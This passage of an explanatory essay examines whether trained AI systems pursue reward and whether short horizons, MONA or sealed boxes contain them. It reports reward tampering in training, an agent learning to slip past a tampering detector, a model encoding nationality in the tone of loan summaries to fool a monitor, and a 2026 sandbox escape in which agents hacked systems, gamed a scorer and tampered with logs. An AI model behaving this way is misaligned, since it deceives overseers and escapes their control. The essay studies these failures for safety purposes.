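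Turner agrees that AIXI would kill its users and control its reward forever, but he doubts whether anything people train will come to resemble AIXI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which Cohen co-wrote, calls self-preservation combined with reward tampering the optimal strategy for maximising reward, if feasible. Turner could accept that too, since training doesn't always find the optimal strategy.

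He limits his argument to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust a policy without learning a model of the world, and he expects trained agents to care about reward to some lesser degree. He also says that he hadn't yet analysed systems that begin as language models. This gap is now important because these systems start with knowledge that the trash robot lacks. The robot knows nothing about reward when its training starts, so training has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. A language model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. If it reasons about what the grader will reward and then succeeds, the update can strengthen that reasoning.

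### Cohen's reply

When the Hear This Idea interviewers raised the objection with Cohen, he suggested dropping the word "reward". In his example, an agent playing unfamiliar video games must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing. The agent could interfere with the equipment that delivers that observation. On this view, the 2022 argument needs only an agent that learns its goal from observations, whether or not we call them rewards.

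He also asked whether a system could collect far more reward than any person could "without trying". It might do so by trying very hard at the task. Cohen would describe such a chess program as convinced that reward comes only from winning, while someone else would say it just wants to win. He regards these as two descriptions of the same thing, and says both require an enormous bias towards one hypothesis. In his terms, Turner is denying premise 4, not premise 1.

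The translation makes the two positions easier to compare, but it doesn't settle which is right. Cohen thinks designers would struggle to produce the bias. On Turner's account, ordinary training produces it without special effort, because the network learns to pursue the task before it can understand the reward channel. Such a network has no uncertainty about its goal, so it has no reason to run the test with the sheet of paper. Cohen's case is strongest for systems that must keep learning what people want while they work, and he expects the most useful systems to be of this kind.

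He thinks the comparison with evolution is weak. Evolution is slow and unfinished, and it works only through lives people actually live. Sperm banks are too recent for it to have adapted people to them. A training program with a learned model of the world could simulate such novelties in advance and train the policy on them. A policy that pursues a stand-in for reward would then do badly in the simulated cases, and training would select against it.

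Real cases can have the same effect if the grader makes mistakes. Suppose that in 2% of training tasks a faulty test gives 0 to correct work and 1 to a particular wrong answer. A system that always does the task properly earns 0.98 on average, while one that produces whatever the grader scores highly earns 1, so training favours the second. With a faultless grader, both would earn 1 and training would favour neither.

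### Do language models pursue reward?

OpenAI's o3 is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment site, examined that reasoning during a part of o3's training meant to improve its abilities. As training went on, the model did more *metagaming*, the post's term for reasoning about how its work would be rewarded, graded or overseen. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games.

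Reasoning about a grader doesn't prove that the model aims to please it, just as a student who asks what the exam will cover may still want to learn the subject. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical forum post, includes the researchers' statements that successful reward hacking stayed very low over the same period and that metagaming isn't harmful in itself.

A better test is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour follows. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI. They wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe a world in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained one copy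 of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same tasks. If R is the rate of behaviour f, G the grader and D the other authority, the measure is

R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The second authority is needed because a model that learns only the grader's preferences might conclude that users share them, and adopt them for the users' sake. Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but models can recognise that as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that.

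In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then can't finish its coding work without it. Højmark and colleagues compared an early and a late version of o3 from the same training run, with about 300 attempts in each condition:

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
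|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing barely changed its behaviour. But believing that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly honest. A second task, in which the model is under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, produced similar results.

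The documents about honesty resemble the tasks, so Højmark and colleagues also tested coding-style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four versions of o3 and 14 coding tests, the model's average tendency to side with the grader grew during training, whether the grader's preference conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The growth was clear on some tests but doubtful on others.

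They then measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks, where the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. When the models chose between two ways of writing a list in Python, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b at least seems to have learned something broader than that.

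Højmark and colleagues also summarise similar findings reported by other developers. In about 5% of a sample of training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader it never mentioned. For Claude Fable 5, researchers suppressed the network's internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation was apparently helping the model earn reward.

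The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and the versions tested had received no safety training. A commenter on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* noticed that the released o3 scored lower than the two training versions and concluded that safety training was probably the reason. If so, safety training could have removed the tendency or taught the model to conceal it. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before their method worked, so if they applied it to a new model and found no reward-seeking, the result would be hard to interpret.

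These experiments are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning leaves a network indifferent to how people score it. They don't refute Turner, because none of them tests the choice in his definition, between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without reward. When a late o3 breaks its promise, it also finishes the task. Following a grader's preferences is also much less extreme than seizing the equipment that delivers the score. Premise 1 now has some support for language models, but in a weaker form than the one in the 2022 argument.

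### If the system wants something else

If Turner is right and a trained system aims at clean streets, it gains nothing from a photograph of a clean street in front of its camera. This removes the main reason for intervening in its reward, but the system may have another. Turner's essay reports Quintin Pope's remark that such a system would probably want control of the button so that nobody could use it to change the system's values. Pope classes this as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, but the designers lose control of the reward channel in either case.

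The objection is a bigger problem for boxing. If a trained system in BoMAI's room aims at clean streets rather than reward, its goal doesn't stop at the end of the episode, and the best time to act is after the operator has left with its advice. Getting zero reward for the remaining steps if the door opens early doesn't deter it as it deters BoMAI, because it isn't aiming at reward. Those zeros would still train the network to avoid opening the door early. But rewards given in the room can't discourage advice that pleases the operator during the episode and takes effect only after it ends.

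A designer who wants to box a trained system should hope that premise 1 holds for it, because the episode limit restrains a system that wants reward, and only in the present episode.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew this distinction in *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report. He separates systems that seek reward on the episode from systems with goals that extend beyond it. A system of the second kind that understands its training may also pursue reward, because a system that scores badly gets retrained and may lose its goals. Carlsmith calls this scheming when the system does it to gain power later. Applied to the sealed room, the possibilities look like this:

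| What the system ultimately aims at | Why it earns reward in the room | What it gains from events after the door opens |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in this episode | It wants the reward | Nothing |
| Some state of the outside world | Training strengthened the rewarded behaviour | Possibly its whole aim |
| Some state of the outside world, with reward as a means | High reward protects its aim from retraining | Possibly its whole aim, and it can wait for a good opportunity |

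All three may behave identically during training. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish the first row from the third, because both kinds of system respond to what they believe the grader rewards. The late o3's 78-point difference is therefore evidence of reward-seeking, but not evidence that an episode limit would contain it.

### Incentives that reach across episodes

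Carlsmith also warns that the episode the designers have in mind may differ from the period over which training actually encourages a system to care about consequences. An experiment in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) had already shown how this can happen. The paper studies learners that can change their own future inputs, as a news service does if it makes its readers' clicks easier to predict. It calls an incentive *hidden* when the learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there. Setting a learner to count only its immediate reward is supposed to hide every incentive to influence the future.

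Their test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. A properly myopic agent still takes the immediate gain, as it would with the button that gives +1 now and −10 later, so Krueger and colleagues count an agent as failing if it mostly cooperates.

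A plain REINFORCE learner that counted only the immediate reward almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes their settings. With large populations, the learners often failed. Each learner still counted only its immediate reward, but the ones that had cooperated a step earlier now received higher rewards, so population-based training copied them.

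The agents could fail even when the outer process made its selection after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer process picked up a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time and is now receiving the benefit. They found the same effect without an outer process in *Q-learning*, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. In three of five runs, a Q-learner that counted only its immediate reward cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time.

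A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that in a share p of the learner's records, the previous move was the same as the current one. The average reward is then

- 0.5 − p for defecting
- p − 1 for cooperating.

Once p passes 0.75, cooperating appears to yield more reward, although defecting would have yielded more on every occasion. This happens because the learner credits its present move with reward that its past move produced, not because it plans for future reward.

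Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*. The learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, so whatever one learner invests in a copy benefits the next to arrive. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the plain learners in most cases, though it still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. In a simulated news service, population-based training improved the predictions faster but also changed readers' interests and drove readers away faster. Context swapping didn't work well there.

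These were toy systems, and the prisoner's dilemma policy had a single adjustable number. Researchers have since tried shorter training horizons on language models. But the problem that Krueger and colleagues identified doesn't depend on size, and people can act as the outer process. For example, a company might train 20 versions of an adviser, each on reward within the episode, and keep the one with the best ratings after six months of use. A version whose early answers make operators easier to please later will have an advantage. The company would then be selecting for reward across episodes, even though the training program never adds it up that way. BoMAI's explicit planning rule isn't vulnerable to this kind of drift, but a trained network in its place would be.

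### Reward from far away

Even a system that does want reward may have a broader idea of reward than its designers intended. In 2026 Redwood Research asked whether reward-seekers would respond to *distant incentives*, such as reward offered for a later date or reward from a party other than the developer.

It is hard to tell from training whether a system seeks reward only within the current episode or reward at any time and from anyone. If every reward so far arrived within the episode and came from the developer, both goals fit the system's history equally well, as the distal and proximal hypotheses did. They lead to different behaviour only when someone outside offers the system reward. Developers could make false offers during training and penalise the system for accepting, but it might learn only to recognise false offers.

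Suppose honest work in a ten-step episode earns 6 units. An outsider promises that if the system slips a certain instruction into its answer, the outsider will later run a copy of the system for 1,000 steps at the full reward of 1 unit per step. The offer is worth nothing to a system that counts only the present episode, but a system that counts the copy's reward as its own and assigns the promise a 1% chance of being kept values it at 10 units and would give up all 6 units from honest work to get it. The outsider could be a rival company, a thief who has stolen the network, or another AI system.

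If reward-seekers respond to such offers, premise 8 holds for them no matter how short the designers make the episode. The boxed system would then act like the patient agent in the earlier comparison, which gives up reward today to get a plan out through the operator. It would also care about the outside world, because its later reward would depend on who ends up able to provide it. Developers could make some use of this, for example by promising later reward for honest reports of faults that they can't yet check. For that to work, they would have to offer more than anyone else, and the system would have to believe them.

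BoMAI's designers would want a system that ignores offers of reward from beyond the episode, and Højmark and colleagues' method could help to look for one. They varied what the grader prefers but not when the reward arrives. Someone could train one copy of a model on documents in which graders revise old scores a year later, after seeing what the answers led to, and another copy on documents in which every score is final. If the two copies gave different advice, the first would be responding to reward from beyond the episode.

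## What have experiments with short horizons and sealed environments shown?

Nobody has built BoMAI, but some evidence exists about both its short horizon and its sealed environment. Researchers have trained agents on short horizons and counted how often they tampered with their rewards. AI companies have run capable agents in environments meant to isolate them, and in the summer of 2026 some of those agents got out.

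### Feedback stored in movable blocks

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, trained agents to collect apples in a simulated 3D world where they could reach their own reward channel. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, so an agent could change it by pushing a block, much as overwriting a memory cell would change BoMAI's reward.

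Under ordinary training, which counts reward over the whole episode, the agent learned to move the blocks and collected few apples. Uesato and colleagues compared it with myopic agents that learned from *approval*. Approval is a score for each action that already accounts for the action's long-term consequences, so a myopic agent can do well by maximising only its next score.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
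|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with a reward the agent couldn't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The short horizon stopped the myopic agents from going out of their way to create chances to tamper, but they still tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples. BoMAI has a longer horizon because it counts reward over a whole episode, so it could spend some steps preparing to influence the operator in later ones.

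*Decoupled approval* addresses the opportunism. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and gets feedback on the other. Suppose the true approval is 1 for collecting apples and −1 for tampering, and tampering adds 10 to whatever score the blocks hold. An agent that gets feedback on the action it carries out receives 9 for tampering and 1 for working. If a decoupled agent tampers 30% of the time, the extra 10 is added equally often to feedback on tampering and feedback on working, so feedback averages 2 for tampering and 4 for working, and training favours work. The proof assumes that tampering shifts every score by the same amount. BoMAI would break that assumption if it persuaded its operator to approve of persuasion.

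The detector, a neural network, caught every case of tampering by the ordinary agent. But an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered in 46% of episodes without setting it off. A monitor in BoMAI's room could fail in the same way if BoMAI can learn over many episodes what the monitor notices.

### How MONA trains an agent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed the idea of myopic approval further. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), targets reward hacking that needs several steps, but not reward hacking that takes only one.

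At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

rᵢ + E[rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T],

the immediate reward plus all the reward expected until the final step, T. MONA replaces everything after the first term with an approval score, Aᵢ, and favours the action that maximises

rᵢ + Aᵢ.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to give it without seeing what the action leads to.

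Suppose an agent can either work honestly or use its first step to set up a trick. Honest work earns 0.6 now and 5.4 later, while the trick earns nothing now and 10 later. Ordinary training counts both present and later reward, so it favours the trick by 10 to 6. MONA counts only the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval of the step. If the overseer gives an approval of 0.3 to the honest step and 0.1 to the trick's first step, MONA favours honest work by 0.9 to 0.1. The overseer doesn't need to recognise the trick, as long as its first step doesn't look especially useful. If that step looked useful enough to earn an approval of 1, MONA would favour the trick by 1 to 0.9.

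MONA and BoMAI both stop the later consequences of an action from affecting its reward. BoMAI keeps the door shut so that the operator can't observe those consequences. MONA's overseer could observe them but mustn't use them in the score, so the agent doesn't have to be sealed in. MONA also gives a step no credit for rewards that arrive later in the same episode, whereas BoMAI counts them.

The third difference, a disadvantage for MONA, is that BoMAI is myopic by construction, while a network trained with MONA might still optimize for later steps. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee that the agent won't hack its reward.

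The MONA paper uses a causal graph, as Cohen and colleagues did, to show what an agent has an incentive to control. Under MONA, this includes the present state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but nothing that comes later. The agent still gains by misleading the overseer about the present action, just as BoMAI gains by misleading the operator.

### The agent that blocks the camera

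One of their tests resembles the example of the sheet of paper in front of the camera. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid and pushes two boxes towards a hole in one corner. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole undetected. The intended solution would earn 0.92 if it took eight steps, and the trick would earn 1.80 if it took 20.

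To produce the approval scores, Farquhar and colleagues first computed a policy that always does the intended thing, then scored each action by how well that policy could continue from the resulting position. They trained agents ten times with each method. The figures in their released data, which Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports, show a complete reversal:

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box as intended |
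|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

An agent might avoid a trick only because it never discovers the trick. To test for this, Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained the behaviour away. This is the most useful result for BoMAI because it shows that the shorter horizon changed which behaviour earned the most reward, and didn't just keep the agent from finding the trick.

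They also tried horizons between one step and the whole episode. Agents blocked the camera more often with longer horizons. When random noise was added to the approval scores, agents needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon gave good performance without camera-blocking. When agents needed two or three boxes to block the camera, even longer horizons were safe.

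This fits Cohen's unease about lengthening the horizon. Whether a horizon is safe depends on how long the shortest available trick takes, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that designers of a real system won't know this. A longer horizon also moves forward with the agent, unlike BoMAI's fixed episode. If the agent's choice at step 1 takes the reward at step 2 into account, that choice depends on what the agent will do at step 2, which in turn depends on the reward at step 3. Rewards beyond the horizon can therefore influence the present choice indirectly.

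The grid is very simple, though, and its overseer's approval comes from a policy that already solves the task correctly, which is an advantage no real overseer would have.

### Two tasks for language models

The other experiments gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, tasks with two steps. In the first task, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another copy of the model scores the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The code's score is mainly the share of the tests it passes. The model therefore builds part of its own reward channel, and it can make the second step easier by writing correct but trivial tests in the first step.

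Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that its code could pass without solving the problem. When asked for code to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. Across all the problems, ordinary training produced higher measured rewards, but the MONA model's code did better on a separate set of good tests that neither model had seen.

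The test-writing score counts for a tenth as much as the code score. If thorough tests let the code pass 70% and trivial ones let it pass everything, ordinary training credits the first step with about 0.8 for thorough tests and 1.1 for trivial ones. MONA credits it with about 0.1 either way. This gives the model no reason to prefer either kind of test, so it presumably kept something like its original habits. BoMAI similarly has no reason to prefer one outcome in the outside world over another, but it has no original habits to keep.

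In the second task, the model summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicts the right answer, while income and expenses predict it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalises summaries that mention nationality. A right decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

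The ordinary model exceeded that limit while almost never triggering the monitor. The data marked English applicants for rejection, and the model described their finances more doubtfully than those of otherwise identical Welsh applicants, then used that tone to decide. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's performance collapsed. The MONA model scored close to 0.4, and the change made little difference to its score.

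The monitor probably didn't cause the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally gave a bonus for mentioning nationality instead of a penalty, and the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

### When the overseer looks at results

MONA's protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and used the resulting score as approval. The model being trained could no longer cooperate with its own later step, but it learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the copy, and nationality again influenced the decisions.

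BoMAI's designers face the same choice when they decide whether to delay its reward until people have tried its advice. The loan experiment suggests that a network can learn to exploit the extra path even when someone else takes the final step.

Expert forecasts can also lead an overseer to approve hidden signals. An overseer might ask a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, how well each application will turn out. Traders who noticed the hidden signal in a summary would predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why the forecast was high. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect that overseers should usually approve only actions whose usefulness they can see for themselves.

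### What the short horizon costs

Under MONA, a good plan that the overseer can't understand gets no more approval than a bad one. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, for an agent trained with MONA to learn such a move.

MONA provably does at least as well as an expert overseer if the approval for each action equals the reward the expert would go on to collect after it. The agent can choose the expert's action at every step, and it chooses another only if that leads to more expected reward. BoMAI has a similar guarantee relative to its mentor, but it can also search for plans that the operator can judge only once they are complete, whereas MONA needs separate approval for each part of a plan.

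Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for systems whose plans people can't follow. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still notice and correct reward hacking in those. MONA also doesn't help with tricks that fit into one step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Designers can make the steps smaller, but a very capable agent might do serious damage in a step that looks small.

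### Follow-up work and doubts

Heath's study tested a way to estimate approval when nobody can compute it perfectly. He trained two simple statistical models on examples from the camera grid, one to predict intended behaviour and the other to predict camera-blocking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. In the best run the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

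That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most versions only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, as he points out, so the zero is almost no evidence of safety. His figures for ordinary training and perfect approval come from the original data, so they are a check on the published result, not an independent replication.

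In one failed experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but never settled on it, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA would have prevented it. The successful tests all used environments designed to make a multi-step trick profitable and easy to spot. They show that MONA can prevent such a trick, but not how often ordinary training would produce one elsewhere.

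A shorter horizon can lead to a better long-term result by luck. In one small decision problem, an agent that looks one step ahead ends with a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead ends with −91. By the same kind of luck, a myopic agent could set up a multi-step trick because the first move happened to earn immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than deliberate planning, but it prevents them from proving that a short horizon excludes any class of tricks.

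They also cite the researcher Richard Ngo's concern that a network could learn to plan for the long term within its reasoning, even with myopic training. None of the experiments tests this, because the agents were not capable enough, and their environments were too limited, for them to form goals beyond the task.

### The isolation that failed in 2026

Evidence about sealed environments comes mainly from accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills in *sandboxes*, software environments meant to confine a program. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls that should have kept them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

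METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR inferred that the agents' motive was to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheats. They also tried to tamper with logs.

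Earlier reports gave a different motive. In July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers that would let them pass the test. Stealing answers leaves the scoring unchanged, whereas an agent that studies the scorer to get a cheat accepted is acting on the reward channel. If METR is right, the incident is much closer to the 2022 argument than an ordinary theft of answers would be.

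METR's conclusion is tentative, however, because its investigators had six days at OpenAI and, as Fortune reported in August, OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, which makes it harder to infer motives from what the agents wrote. A score in an evaluation also isn't necessarily a reward in training. The agents may have pursued a high score because they thought that was their assignment, so the incident doesn't show whether trained systems want reward.

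When the isolation failed, premise 6 held again, at least in part. The sandboxes were meant to leave the agents nothing useful to do in the outside world. Once the agents could get out, they could use other computers and one another to try to influence the scorer. The published accounts show agents working towards control of the channel, but the agents did not gain the lasting control that Cohen's conclusion needs, because OpenAI eventually stopped them.

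The sandboxes ran on shared infrastructure with network routes to other machines, and software had to block every route an agent might exploit. BoMAI's computer has no network connection, so an escape through software doesn't show that an agent could escape BoMAI's room through concrete and a vacuum. If anything, such an escape supports Cohen's view that engineers should rely on a barrier with few routes to check. But agents that write and test software need tools and connections, so their developers have a strong reason to choose a sandbox, the weaker barrier.

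The incident also shows how long a leak can go unnoticed or uncorrected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The news site CyberScoop reports that the behaviour began more than two months before the breach, and that OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's agents had also escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies.

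OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails OpenAI uses in production would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This gives some support to Cohen's suggestion of ending an episode at the first sign of a leak. OpenAI now plans stronger network protections, tighter confinement, more monitoring and changes to training.

Stronger containment would make escape harder but no less useful to the agent. BoMAI's door rule also removes the benefit of escaping. A company could copy the rule by stopping an agent's run and cancelling its score whenever the agent reached an outside system. This would deter the agent only if it cared about that score and the company detected the escape.
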